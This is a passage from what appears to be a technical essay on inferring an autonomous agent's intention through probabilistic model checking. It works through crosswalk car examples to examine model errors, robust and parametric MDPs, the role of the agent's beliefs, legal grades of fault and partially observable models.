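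An error can also change which policy counts as the careful one. In *Quantifying Faulty Assumptions in Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Systems*, Carr, Wongpiromsarn and Topcu (2023) model a car just before a crosswalk with a pedestrian at the edge. The safest action is to go if the pedestrian's probability of moving is below 0.5, and to stop if it is higher. An investigator who puts the probability at 0.55 when it is really 0.45 would mistake the dangerous action for the careful one. The two actions are about equally risky this close to 0.5, so agency is low and the weighting limits the error's effect on the verdict. The weighting gives less protection if the estimate is far off.

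If a model omits a variable, its results can be wrong even when all its probabilities are correct on average. Suppose one pedestrian in five is running, and braking stops the car in a runner's path. At "fast", the car hits runners with probability 0.9 if it brakes and 0.2 if it coasts, and hits walkers with probability 0.15 if it brakes and 0.95 if it coasts. The averages are 0.3 for braking and 0.8 for coasting, as in the original model. But a car that distinguishes runners from walkers can lower the probability of a collision to 0.8 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.16 by braking for walkers and coasting for runners, or raise it to 0.94 by doing the opposite, so the model's minimum is too high and its maximum is too low.

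The agent's probability is also wrong. If the investigator records that the careful car brakes for four pedestrians out of five and puts that frequency into the model, the agent's probability is 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.4. The quotient at "fast" is then 0.2, although no car could be more careful. If the investigator instead uses the true figure of 0.16 from the logs, the quotient is −0.28, which at least shows that something is missing.

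Merging states that differ can distort all three probabilities. Suppose the investigator saves memory by merging "slow" and "fast" into one state and averaging their probabilities. In the merged state, the car hits the pedestrian with probability 0.15 if it brakes and 0.5 if it coasts. What the car does at "far" no longer matters, so the minimum collision probability at "far" rises from 0.06 to 0.15 and the maximum falls from 0.62 to 0.5. The car coasts when slow and brakes when fast, but the merged model represents this as braking half the time, with a collision probability of 0.325. The car's quotient is now 0.5 and its agency is 0.35.

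*Harmonic-Mean Aggregation of Continuous-Time Markov Chains with Reachability Error Bounds* (2026) analyses such merging for continuous-time models with no choices left in them, as is the case once a policy is fixed. One source of error is the gap between the reachability probabilities of neighbouring merged blocks. This suggests using a coarse grid where the car is far from anyone and a fine one near the crosswalk.

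### How errors add up over a run

For small errors in many places, there is a general bound. Let *δ* be the largest amount of probability that the model assigns to the wrong next states, over all states and actions. Imagine the real road and the model running side by side under the same policy, with their chance events matched as closely as possible. At each step the two runs separate with probability at most *δ*, so after *H* steps they are still together with probability at least (1 − *δ*)^*H*. For the probability of reaching the target set within *H* steps, this gives

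error ≤ 1 − (1 − *δ*)^*H*

The bound holds for every policy, so it also holds for the highest and lowest probabilities. If each of the three probabilities can be wrong by *ε*, the quotient can shift by up to 2*ε* divided by the computed agency, as with numerical errors. The table uses *δ* = 0.01 and a computed agency of 0.5.

| Steps | Largest error in each probability | Largest shift in the quotient |
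| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 0.06 | 0.23 |
| 12 | 0.11 | 0.45 |
| 30 | 0.26 | More than 1 |

In the car study, a car needs at least about 12 steps to cover the 60-metre road, given its top speed of 5 metres per second and assuming each step lasts a second. Over 12 steps, even if every transition probability is correct to within one percentage point, the bound allows the quotient to shift by almost the gap between the two thresholds. Over 30 steps, it allows any quotient.

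Without a limit on the number of steps, the bound rises to 1 and is useless. Small errors can then change the actual result a lot, not just the bound, as in the example of the car that circles a block looking for a parking space. On each lap, it had a 0.001 chance of hitting a pedestrian and the same chance of finding a space. If the chance of hitting a pedestrian is really 0.003, the probability that the car eventually hits someone is 0.75 instead of 0.5. An error of 0.002 per lap changes the result by 0.25 because the car drives hundreds of laps.

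Reinforcement learning researchers call results of this kind simulation lemmas. The standard version, which *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) states in full, applies to rewards discounted by a factor *γ* for each step of delay. Its bound has 1 − *γ* in the denominator, so it grows without limit as *γ* approaches 1. Reachability probabilities have no discount, which corresponds to *γ* = 1. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) proves a sharper bound, which improves on the standard one most when the errors are large or *γ* is close to 1.

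These bounds are pessimistic because they assume the largest error at every step. A version in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) splits the total into the errors at each step, so each error can be weighted by how often it occurs under the policy. In the toy example, this weighting gives the exact changes of 0.28 and 0.08, whereas the general bound for two steps with an error of 0.4 is 0.64.

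### A range for each probability

An investigator who knows only that braking at "fast" hits the pedestrian with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 can put the whole range into the model. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) surveys such models, called robust MDPs, which replace the single transition function with a set of possible ones. In the simplest case, an interval MDP, each transition probability has a lower and an upper limit.

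Value iteration needs only one extra step. To find the highest collision probability, the algorithm sorts the possible next states by their current values and assigns each its lower probability limit. It then distributes the remaining probability, starting with the most dangerous state and filling each up to its upper limit. At "fast", braking leads to "hit" or "passed", each with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7. The lower limits add up to 0.6, and giving the remaining 0.4 to "hit" raises its probability to 0.7. To find the lowest collision probability, the algorithm gives the 0.4 to "passed" instead.

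The minimum at "far" then lies between 0.06 and 0.14, the car's own probability lies between 0.27 and 0.55, and the maximum is 0.62 throughout. It would be natural to get the range of the quotient by combining the least and most favourable of these figures:

lowest: (0.27 − 0.14) / (0.62 − 0.14) = 0.27

highest: (0.55 − 0.06) / (0.62 − 0.06) = 0.875

Both combinations are impossible because this car and the most careful policy would be braking on the same road. In the first, late braking works well for the car and badly for the policy, and the second is the reverse. If the same value applies to the car and the policy, the quotient ranges from 0.375 to 0.854.

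The difference is much greater at "fast". The car brakes there, exactly as the most careful policy does, so its quotient is 0 whatever the true probability is. Bounding the two probabilities separately allows 0.7 for the car and 0.3 for the minimum, which gives a quotient as high as (0.7 − 0.3) / (0.8 − 0.3) = 0.8. That value could be taken as evidence that the car intends to hit someone, even though it is braking as hard as it can.

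Even the correct range at "far" includes the upper threshold. A cautious investigator would give a verdict only if the whole range fell on one side of the threshold, and here would have to report that the result is inconclusive. The range for agency, 0.48 to 0.56, also includes its usual threshold of 0.5. Requiring robust verdicts therefore makes them rarer, and the ranges themselves need evidence. If the probabilities come from data, Suilen and colleagues suggest deriving the ranges from confidence intervals. They also note that the standard algorithms usually require every possible transition to have a lower limit above zero. A range then cannot express doubt about whether a transition is possible, although there are ways around this for interval MDPs.

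### Unknowns that move together

Interval MDPs treat each range as independent of the others, a property called rectangularity, but real unknowns are often linked. A wet road weakens braking everywhere, yet independent ranges allow the road to be slippery at one metre and dry at the next.

Suppose braking at "far" may also work less well than the investigator assumed, slowing the car in time with a probability between 0.5 and 0.8. If the two ranges are independent, the quotient at "far" can be anything from 0.26 to 0.854. The highest value occurs when early braking works well and late braking works badly. Now suppose both probabilities depend on the same wetness, so that the probability of slowing down in time falls evenly from 0.8 to 0.5 as the probability of a collision after late braking rises from 0.3 to 0.7. On the wettest road, the minimum is then 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 and the quotient is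 (0.55 − 0.35) / (0.62 − 0.35) = 0.74. On the driest road, the quotient is still 0.375. This entire range lies between the thresholds, so the state-level test is inconclusive for every road in the assumed range. With independent ranges, the investigator could not rule out a finding of intention.

Linking the unknowns makes the computation harder. If the intervals are independent, the investigator needs six computations per model instead of three, because each of the three probabilities has a lower and an upper limit. Each computation takes polynomial time. If unknowns in different states depend on each other, even finding the worst case for one fixed policy is NP-hard in general, according to Suilen and colleagues, so no algorithm is likely to be fast on all such models.

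Between these two cases, the amount of computation depends on the shape of the set of possible probabilities. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (Pérez, 2026) studies discounted rewards when this set is defined by any system of linear inequalities. If the inequalities for different actions are independent, evaluating a fixed policy takes polynomial time, and deciding whether some policy can guarantee a given value is in NP, the class of problems whose positive answers are quick to check. If the actions available in one state may depend on each other, the paper places the second problem in the larger class PSPACE.

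*Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems* (Berthon, Katoen and colleagues, 2026) compares how hard it is to check that a limit on the probability of reaching a given state holds for all strategies and all possible values of the unknowns. The check takes polynomial time if each transition probability may be off independently by up to a fixed amount. With a fixed number of shared unknowns, the problem is in both NP and co-NP, which means that positive and negative answers both have proofs that are quick to check. If the number of shared unknowns is not fixed, the problem becomes a question about all real solutions of a system of polynomial conditions, and the known methods for answering it scale badly.

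Their example has two companies that can each treat their wastewater or discharge it into a river. If only one treats it, water of normal quality improves with probability 0.5 + *x*, and good water stays good with probability 0.75 − *x*, where the unknown *x* lies between 0 and 0.25. One company can therefore secure good water after two steps with probability (0.5 + *x*) × (0.75 − *x*), which is never below 0.375, because any change in *x* that lowers one factor raises the other. If the two probabilities varied independently, both could be 0.5, and the guaranteed probability would drop to 0.25.

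The same paper shows that a small error in the model can change the verdict when a result lies exactly at a threshold. In the original river model, one company can reach high quality in the next step with probability 0.5. If every probability may be off by 0.05, the company can no longer guarantee that probability. The average agency of 0.50 in the car study is just as sensitive to small errors.

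Worst-case reasoning can also hide differences between policies. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Abate, Badings and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one action is always twice as likely as another to lead to a reward, but both probabilities may be zero, so in the worst case the two actions are equally useless. The paper proposes choosing, among the policies that do best in the worst case, one that no other policy beats across the remaining cases, and it gives an algorithm that adds little to the usual computation. It points out that wind does not adjust itself to defeat a drone. Road conditions do not adjust themselves to incriminate a car either, so for the intention method the worst case alone is a poor summary, and it is better to see how the quotient changes over the whole range.

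### Solving for the number that matters

Parametric model checking does this by keeping the unknown as a symbol. Write *h* for the probability that braking at "fast" hits the pedestrian. The minimum at "far" is 0.2*h*, the car's own probability is 0.06 + 0.7*h*, and the maximum is 0.62. Together they give

quotient(far) = (0.06 + 0.5*h*) / (0.62 − 0.2*h*)

for all values of *h* from 0.3 to 0.7. The same *h* appears above and below the line, so the impossible combinations never arise. Setting the quotient to 0.75 and solving for *h* gives about 0.62. The two sides no longer have to argue about the exact value of *h*, only about whether it is above or below 0.62.

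They could settle that by experiment. If a car on a similar road brakes at "fast" 18 times in front of a dummy and hits it 5 times, Hoeffding's inequality puts *h* below 0.60 with 95 per cent confidence. Eighteen trials are enough to settle this question, although they would give a very rough measurement for most purposes.

For a realistic model the formulas can become enormous, and the most careful and most dangerous policies may differ between parts of the range, with a separate formula for each policy. For small changes, an investigator can use just the slope. *Asymptotic Bounds for Quantitative Verification of Perturbed Probabilistic Systems* (2013) analyses how a reachability probability responds to small changes around a reference value. In the toy example, the slope of the quotient at *h* = 0.3 is about 1, so an error of 0.01 in *h* shifts the quotient by about 0.01. At *h* = 0.7 the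 slope is 1.4, because agency is lower there.

If some values of *h* are more plausible than others, a range discards that information. Suilen and colleagues describe models that add a probability distribution over the unknowns. For example, a distribution derived from weather records can be used to estimate how likely a drone is to fly safely on a random day. If every value of *h* between 0.3 and 0.7 is equally likely, the quotient reaches 0.75 with probability 0.19. A court could find that figure more useful than a range from 0.375 to 0.854, provided that it accepts the distribution.

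In 2024, Suilen and colleagues found basic support for interval MDPs in the model checkers PRISM and Storm, slightly better in PRISM, and more advanced support for parametric models in Storm. The investigator needs neither interval nor parametric models if the dispute is between a few complete models, such as one from the manufacturer and one from the other side. The investigator can then run the ordinary method on each and compare the quotients. This keeps all the links between the unknowns, but it guarantees nothing about the models in between.

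### What the counterfactual traces leave untested

The counterfactual loop also changes circumstances of the accident, such as the slipperiness of the road, and computes the quotient again. It isn't a test of this kind, though, because it keeps the rules that connect circumstances to outcomes. In the car study, the model determines how well the brakes work at each degree of slipperiness, and an error in that relationship would be present in all 21 traces.

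Using more traces does not average out an error in the environment model. The standard deviation of the final quotient is small, but it measures only how much the result depends on which circumstances the program happened to draw. It would be just as small if the brakes in the model were twice as good as real ones.

When Cano Córdoba and colleagues relax the strict definition of intention, they allow for errors in the agent's model, but not in the analyst's. Moving the thresholds allows for an agent that falls short of the best policy, but it does not correct a wrong maximum or minimum. The toy example shows that such errors can make the quotient too high or too low.

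To test the model itself, the investigator has to compare its predictions with observations that were not used to build it, such as braking distances on the same stretch of road or films of people crossing there. This would be easy for brakes but much harder for pedestrians, because the maximum depends on how people react to a car that is trying to hit them, which nobody can test by experiment.

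## What goes wrong when the agent's beliefs are left out?

Even a perfect environment model describes the road as it is, while the agent acts on the road as its sensors and programming represent it. For a machine, "belief" need mean no more than that representation. Cano Córdoba and colleagues call the missing beliefs an intrinsic limitation of studying policies, and cite the philosopher Michael Bratman for the link between intending an outcome and believing that one's act promotes it. A cook who mistakes salt for sugar spoils the pudding without intending to, while a poisoner who mistakes sugar for arsenic intends harm but serves a harmless cup of tea. Reachability probabilities show how well an action actually serves the outcome, so judging intention by them would give the wrong answer for both people.

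### Two cars with the wrong score

Both errors can occur in the two-stage crosswalk example. The most dangerous policy coasts everywhere and, from "far", hits the pedestrian with probability 0.62. The most careful policy brakes everywhere and hits the pedestrian with probability 0.06.

Suppose a car's detector never registers pedestrians, and the car coasts all the way because that is quickest. Its quotient is 1 in every state where it has a choice. On the trace "far, fast, hit", the average agency is 0.53, excluding the collision itself, so this counts as evidence of intentional behaviour under the method. In the car's believed model, however, the crosswalk is empty and no action can cause a hit. The highest and lowest probabilities of a hit are both 0, so agency is 0 and the quotient is undefined.

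Suppose somebody builds a car to hit pedestrians but swaps its controls, so that it brakes when it intends to coast and coasts when it intends to brake. It tries to coast everywhere, so it brakes everywhere. Its quotient is therefore 0, and the method treats it as doing everything possible to protect the pedestrian.

| Car, at "far" | True probability of a hit | True agency | True quotient | Believed probability | Believed agency | Believed quotient |
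| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never detects the pedestrian | 0.62 | 0.56 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Undefined |
| Wants to hit, controls crossed | 0.06 | 0.56 | 0 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 1 |

Counterfactual traces don't correct these scores. If the road were dry or the parked truck were gone, the first car would still detect nobody and the second would still brake, so adding more traces would only make the wrong verdicts look better supported.

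A false belief matters only if it changes what the agent does. A car that aims for a collision might believe that coasting at "fast" causes one with probability 0.6, when the true probability is 0.8. It will still coast at "fast" and score 1.

But one wrong number in the car's beliefs can change its plan. Suppose the car believes that coasting at "fast" has a 0.2 probability of hitting someone, perhaps because it expects people to jump out of the way of a car that isn't slowing down. Braking there, at 0.3, then looks like the better way to hit someone. By its own beliefs, the car's best plan for a collision is now to coast at "far" and "slow" and brake at "fast". This is the policy of the car examined earlier, which has a quotient of 0.375 at "far" and about 0.20 on the trace "far, fast, hit".

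The same policy would also suit a car that wants to avoid a collision, if it believes that coasting at "slow" is harmless and that its brakes always work at "fast". Such a car expects no collision whatever it does at "far", so it coasts there to save time. The same policy can be an all-out attempt to hit the pedestrian or a sincere attempt to avoid a collision, depending on the car's beliefs. The policy and the true probabilities are identical in both cases, so no calculation from them alone could distinguish the two cars.

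### Policies that see what the car cannot

Beliefs also matter for the comparison policies. Suppose a pedestrian behind a parked truck has stepped left or right with equal chance, and a car too close to stop must steer left or right. The car hits the pedestrian if it steers to the same side. The comparison policies can use the pedestrian's position even though the car cannot see it, so one policy always steers into the pedestrian and another always steers away, which makes the agency 1. If the policies could use only what the car can see, each would hit the pedestrian with probability 0.5, and the agency would be 0.

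Suppose a car always steers left and is being investigated only because it hit a pedestrian, who must therefore have been on the left. In that state, the car's quotient and agency are both 1, the strongest evidence of intention the method can give, although the car had no means of doing better.

Counterfactuals correct part of this error. If the pedestrian had been on the right, the car would have missed them, giving a quotient of 0 and an agency of 1. This case is admissible as a counterfactual trace because steering right would have led to a collision. Averaging the two cases gives a quotient of 0.5, which is no longer enough for a finding of intention.

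The repaired score is still misleading, because a car that had full control and made a moderate effort to hit someone would get the same score. The average also depends on how often each case occurs. If pedestrians step to the left four times out of five, a car that cannot see them has the best chance of hitting them by always steering left. Compared only with the other policies available to such a car, always steering left has a quotient of (0.8 − 0.2) / (0.8 − 0.2) = 1. The ordinary method gives 0.8 if it averages the two cases at their real frequencies, and 0.5 if the analyst samples both sides equally.

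The analyst also has to think of moving the pedestrian, because the automatic method in the car study varies only the surroundings. When the method removes the truck, the analyst can ask what the car would have done if it could have seen the pedestrian. In the other traces, the comparison policies can still depend on the pedestrian's position even when the truck hides it from the car. Models that restrict every policy to what the agent can observe would avoid this problem, but they are much harder to solve.

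### The misread speed sign

Cano Córdoba illustrates a false belief with a car whose faulty perception confuses 30 and 80 on speed limit signs. In a 30 km/h zone, the car accelerates to 80. The method may produce evidence that the car speeds intentionally in slow zones, but inspecting its internal beliefs might show that it was only trying to drive at the limit.

He accepts this as an inherent limitation but argues that the finding is still useful. For other road users, the speeding is a systematic flaw rather than a chance event. The faulty car is "functionally equivalent" to one that speeds on purpose, meaning that the two behave the same. Whether this answer is good enough depends on the purpose of the inquiry.

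If the purpose is to protect other people, the reply is largely right. Someone crossing a street in a slow zone is in the same danger from either car, and an authority deciding whether to take the car off the road doesn't need to know why it speeds. But the two cars are equivalent only where they behave the same way. If the target set is exceeding the limit, the faulty car might score 1 in a 30 zone and 0 in a 50 zone, while a car built to speed everywhere would score 1 in both. An average over the zones would hide this pattern, so the investigator should look at the scores separately. To distinguish the faulty car from one built to speed only in 30 zones, the investigator would have to cover the sign and leave the limit unchanged, which requires a model in which the sign and the limit are separate variables.

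The reply is much weaker if the purpose is to assign blame. Cano Córdoba investigated intention so that the makers of intentionally harmful agents could be held to a higher standard than the makers of negligent ones, and an inquiry that treats a fault as equivalent to an aim can't make that distinction. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) describes a similar step by the English courts, which held in *DPP v Smith* (1961) that people intend the natural consequences of their actions, judged by what a reasonable person would foresee. English law soon abandoned this test because it blurred the line between murder and manslaughter.

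However, if a car's beliefs can excuse the harm it causes, its maker gains from building a car that detects as little as possible. Ashton thinks algorithms might conceivably misjudge likelihoods in ways that keep them from "intending" harm. Under the doctrine of wilful blindness, courts have sometimes treated people who deliberately avoid knowledge as if they had it. Investigators looking into a car's false belief would similarly have to ask how the belief came about, and the maker's test records are a better source for that than the car's policy.

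Functional equivalence doesn't help predict what happens after a repair. With a new sign reader, the faulty car slows down to 30, while the car that speeds on purpose keeps speeding. The crosswalk cars differ even more. If a mechanic gives the first car a working detector, and the car places any value on pedestrians' safety, its probability of a collision could fall from 0.62 to as little as 0.06. If the mechanic uncrosses the controls of the second car, which had the best score before the repair, its probability of a collision rises from 0.06 to 0.62.

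### Is a middling quotient a sign of negligence?

Both the 2023 paper and the thesis describe the careless car's quotient of 0.53 as evidence of intention "in a lower magnitude". The thesis also treats middling quotients as signs of recklessness or negligence, which is a different finding because a weak aim to hit someone differs from a failure to care.

The thesis supports the second reading by observing that a driver who wants to hit a pedestrian would wait until the pedestrian is vulnerable, while a reckless driver would ignore where the pedestrian is. This criterion is sensible, but it concerns how the car's actions change with the pedestrian's position, which an average quotient doesn't measure. An investigator could check this directly by moving the pedestrian in the model and seeing whether the car reacts.

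The quotient is a poor guide to carelessness because many kinds of car get middling values. A car that tosses a coin to choose between braking and coasting hits with probability 0.3025 from "far", which gives a quotient of 0.43. The car that always steers left takes as much care as it can, yet its quotient averages 0.5.

Careless cars can also end up at either end of the scale. In the two-stage example, a car that ignores pedestrians and coasts to save time has a quotient of 1. A car that is usually careful, but overlooks the pedestrian on one run in twenty and coasts throughout that run, hits the pedestrian with probability 0.95 × 0.06 + 0.05 × 0.62 = 0.088. Its quotient is only 0.05, although most people would call an occasional lapse of attention negligence.

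No range of quotients could match the legal grades of fault, because those grades depend partly on the agent's beliefs. Ashton takes his definitions largely from English law and the Model Penal Code, a model statute that many American states have adopted at least in part. Beliefs help define all four of the code's grades.

| Grade | What the person believed | What else the grade requires |
| --- | --- | --- |
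| Purpose | The act could cause the result, even if this was unlikely | Causing the result was the person's conscious object |
| Knowledge | The act was practically certain to cause the result | No wish for the result |
| Recklessness | There was a substantial and unjustifiable risk | Acting anyway, in gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would act |
| Negligence | Perhaps nothing, but the person should have been aware of the risk | Conduct below some standard of care |

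Neither recklessness nor negligence requires a wish for the result. They differ in whether the person was aware of the risk, so a method that ignores the agent's beliefs cannot tell them apart. Machines cannot commit crimes, but one can ask which grade of fault a human driver with the same beliefs and aims would deserve.

| Car | Quotient at "far" | Belief about the pedestrian | Aim | Grade for a human driver |
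| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unseeing, in a hurry | 1 | Nobody is there | Arrive early | Negligence at most |
| Seeing, in a hurry | 1 | Correct | Arrive early | Recklessness |
| Seeing, wants to hit | 1 | Correct | Collision | Purpose |
| Controls crossed, wants to hit | 0 | Correct, but wrong about its own controls | Collision | Purpose |

The first three cars follow the same policy and would get the same score in any environment model. The last car rarely hits anyone, but the law punishes attempts too. Under the British Criminal Attempts Act 1981, a court judges an attempt on the facts as the accused believed them to be. Someone who plants fake explosives bought from an undercover police officer can be guilty of attempting to cause an explosion, even though any correct model would give an explosion zero probability. The same rule can lead to an acquittal. Ashton describes the case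 of a man named Taaffe, who carried cannabis into the country thinking it was currency, which he wrongly believed was illegal to import. The court found him not guilty because he thought he was importing currency, and that was not an offence.

None of the cars in the table reaches the grade of knowledge, because a probability of 0.62 is far from practical certainty. If coasting hit the pedestrian with probability 0.99, the hurried car that sees would reach that grade, because knowledge depends on how likely the agent believes the result to be. Its quotient would still be 1, because the quotient only measures how the agent's policy ranks among the alternatives.

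An agent can act with purpose even when it is very unlikely to succeed. Ashton cites the example of an assassin who fires from so far away that the shot will almost certainly miss. If the target dies, the assassin intended the death, since otherwise people could try long shots with impunity. Suppose the shot hits with probability 0.02. The assassin's quotient is 1, but the agency is only 0.02, so the method reaches no verdict. Counterfactual traces that move the assassin closer could help.

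### Definitions that start from the agent's beliefs

Cano Córdoba points out that belief is central to definitions of blame and responsibility in causal models. He cites, among others, *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018), which defines intention relative to an agent's epistemic state. This state consists of the probabilities the agent assigns to the different ways the world may work and a utility function that scores how much the agent values each possible course of events. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had its action made no difference to that outcome.

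To apply this idea, one calculates the expected utility of the agent's action and compares it with that of an alternative, supposing that the alternative would leave the outcome in question exactly as the original action would. If the alternative is then at least as good for the agent, the agent acted in order to affect that outcome. Since an agent may have several reasons for acting, the definition uses the smallest set of outcomes that passes this test.

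This distinguishes the cars that the quotient could not. Suppose the seeing car that wants a collision values a collision at 1 and everything else at 0. Coasting is then worth 0.62. If braking led to the same collisions, it would also be worth 0.62, so the car coasts in order to affect whether it hits the pedestrian. The hurried cars value only an early arrival. Braking makes them late whatever happens to the pedestrian, so it would be no more attractive if it led to the same collisions as coasting. They therefore don't intend a hit, whether or not they see the pedestrian. The car with crossed controls does intend one, because its position in its believed model is the same as the first car's.

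Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, build on this definition. In their version, an agent intends to cause an outcome if guaranteeing that another action would also cause it would make that other action just as good. Alice waters her plants to make them grow, and if they were sure to grow anyway she would stop watering them. The probabilities and causal links again come from the agent's own model of the world. (They also propose a way to infer intentions from behaviour alone.)

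Both papers discuss a case from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm. Louis wants to kill his uncle and is driving to his uncle's house to do it. The plan makes him so agitated that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Few people would say that he killed his uncle intentionally. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner reach the same result because Louis thought it extremely unlikely that the pedestrian was his uncle. Given that belief, running the pedestrian over was worse than not doing so, which means that Louis did not intend the action itself. Ward and colleagues draw one diagram of the actual situation, in which the pedestrian is the uncle, and another of the situation as Louis sees it, in which they are two people and nothing he does to the pedestrian serves his plan.

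An investigator with a correct environment model would probably get this case wrong. If the target set contains the states in which the uncle is dead, Louis has been raising the probability of reaching it ever since he left home. His quotient would be high along the whole trace, and the trace ends in the target set. Louis did want his uncle dead, but the investigator would mistake the crash for Louis carrying out his plan.

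Ward and colleagues object to the last step of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's older definition of intention. This step determines which value an agent wants for the variable it wants to affect. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner need it because a surgeon who performs a dangerous operation intends to affect whether the patient lives, but doesn't intend the patient's death. They propose that the agent intends the best value it considers possible.

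The objection uses the example of an algorithm that recommends videos and is rewarded when the user watches. It can keep the user watching by showing videos the user likes or addictive ones. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, which gives the algorithm its highest reward. The algorithm cannot cause this, but the older definition counts watching as intended only when the user is asleep, because that is the best possible outcome. It doesn't count the ordinary watching that explains the algorithm's choice of videos.

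The newer definition avoids this by considering circumstances separately. It guarantees an outcome only in the smallest set of circumstances needed to make another policy just as good. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent doesn't intentionally cause an outcome in circumstances where, according to its own model, the outcome would be the same under every policy. The intention method uses agency in a similar way, giving no weight to states in which the agent can change nothing. But agency measures what the agent could actually have changed, including things it knew nothing about.

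Under their definition, a car that steers left, believing the hidden pedestrian is equally likely to be on either side, doesn't intentionally cause the hit, even if it would like one. Steering right is already just as good without any guarantee of a hit. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner prefer the word "hopes" for such cases, as for someone who buys a lottery ticket. That may be too lenient for criminal law, since a driver who hopes to kill somebody and swerves at random might well have been able to go straight on instead. If the model includes that option, with no risk of a hit, the collision counts as intended again.

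### Side effects and what the agent should have known

Both definitions leave out harm that an agent foresees but doesn't want. In one of Ward and colleagues' examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing the fire will destroy Alice's car. He intends to collect the money but not to destroy the car. The law is stricter when such a side effect is practically certain, and English lawyers call this oblique intent. Judges in England and Wales direct juries in murder trials that they may infer intention only if death or serious injury was a virtual certainty and the defendant appreciated this.

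*Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (Ashton, 2021) discusses a standard example in which the owner of an aircraft plants a bomb on board to collect the insurance, with no wish to kill the passengers. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, the owner intends the payment but not the deaths. Ashton therefore adds that an agent obliquely intends a side effect if, by the agent's own estimate, the probability of the side effect exceeds a high threshold, either given the action alone or given that the action achieves its aim. The second condition covers cases such as a bomb with only a 1.5 per cent chance of exploding, where the deaths are unlikely but are certain if the plan works.

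This rule requires the agent's beliefs but not its utility function, so it needs less information than the definitions of direct intention. It also suits model checking fairly well, because both conditions are probabilities of reaching certain states, which a checker could compute if it had the model the agent believes. For the hurried car that sees the pedestrian, the probability of a hit is 0.62, or 0.8 given that the car arrives at the crosswalk fast, as it wants to. Neither probability is close to 1, so the car again counts as reckless.

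Negligence requires a different set of probabilities. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner measure how blameworthy an action is by how much more likely it makes the bad outcome than an alternative would have, with a discount if the alternative is costly:

blameworthiness = largest value, over all alternatives, of (*P*action − *P*alternative) × (*N* − extra cost of the alternative) / *N*

The modeller has to choose the constant *N*, which determines how much costs matter. (Alternatives that are more dangerous than the action count as zero, and those that cost less than the action are not discounted.) Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner don't require the probabilities to be the agent's own. A drunk driver may sincerely believe that an accident is unlikely, and a doctor who never read the warnings may believe the same of a drug's dangers. In such cases, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would use the probabilities that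 the person should have had.

If costs are ignored, the largest difference is *P*agent − *P*min, the numerator of the intention quotient. For the unseeing car, the difference is 0.62 − 0.06 = 0.56 if its detector ought to have worked, and 0 if calculated from the car's own beliefs. For the car that always steers left, the difference is 0 because nobody could have known which side the pedestrian was on. Calculated this way, the intention method's figures are better evidence of blameworthiness than of intention, provided the environment model contains only what a properly equipped car would have known.

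The discount could also replace the awkward rule about slow cars. Suppose *N* is 100, braking all the way takes 10 seconds longer than coasting, and staying parked is treated as equivalent to a 95-second delay. The blameworthiness of coasting is 0.56 × 0.9, or about 0.50, compared with braking, and 0.62 × 0.05, or about 0.03, compared with staying parked. The larger figure counts, so the parked car doesn't affect the result and no rule is needed to exclude it.

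All these definitions assume that the agent has beliefs and that someone can find out what they are. In an English murder trial that Ashton quotes, the judge told the jurors that they could not "take the top of a man's head off" to see his intent. Investigators can inspect a program's code, but Ashton notes that many agents trained by reinforcement learning never explicitly predict the results of their actions. Saying that such a car believed the crosswalk was empty may mean only that its detector reported nobody. The detector's log can confirm this, which is enough to distinguish the car that missed the pedestrian from the two that saw the pedestrian. The investigator would need to know what those two cars were trained to achieve to tell them apart.

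## Can beliefs be added to the model, and at what price?

If an investigator knew what the agent believed, the method would need little change. A model checker could compute the highest and lowest probabilities in the believed model as well as in the environment model, with roughly twice the computation. The quotient from the believed model would show whether the agent did its best to cause the event as it understood the situation. Finding out what the believed model contains is the hard part.

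### Policies that see only what the agent sees

One approach keeps the true model but limits the information a policy can use. A partially observable MDP (POMDP) attaches an observation to each state, and a policy may use only the observations and actions so far. If two states have the same observation, a policy can distinguish them only by remembering what came before, and sometimes not even then. A belief state represents the agent's knowledge as the probability of each state of the world, given everything the agent has observed and done.

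In the earlier example with runners and walkers, one pedestrian in five runs. At "fast", the probability of a hit is 0.9 for runners and 0.15 for walkers if the car brakes, and 0.2 and 0.95 if it coasts. Now give the car a sensor that reports whether the pedestrian is running and is right nine times in ten. The probability of a runner starts at 0.2. If the sensor reports running, Bayes' rule raises it to

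(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.18 / 0.26 ≈ 0.69

A report of walking lowers it to 0.02 / 0.74, or about 0.03. At 0.69, coasting is safer, with a 0.43 probability of a hit against 0.67 for braking. At 0.03, braking is safer, with a 0.17 probability of a hit against 0.93 for coasting. A car that follows the sensor in this way hits the pedestrian with probability 0.24 overall, and no policy with the same sensor can achieve a lower probability.

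| What the comparison policies see | Minimum | Maximum | Agency | Quotient of the car that follows its sensor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whether the pedestrian is running | 0.16 | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.10 |
| The sensor's report | 0.24 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 0 |
| Neither | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.50 | −0.12 |

Only the middle row compares the car with policies that had the same information. The difference is much larger in a single accident. Suppose the sensor mistakes a runner for a walker, and the car brakes and hits the runner. In the fully observable model, braking in front of a runner is the most dangerous action, so the quotient is 1 and the agency is 0.7. In the POMDP, the car's belief that the pedestrian is running is 0.03 when it brakes. Braking is then the most careful action, so the quotient is 0 and the agency is 0.76. A POMDP also gives the right answer for the car that could not see the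 pedestrian behind the truck.

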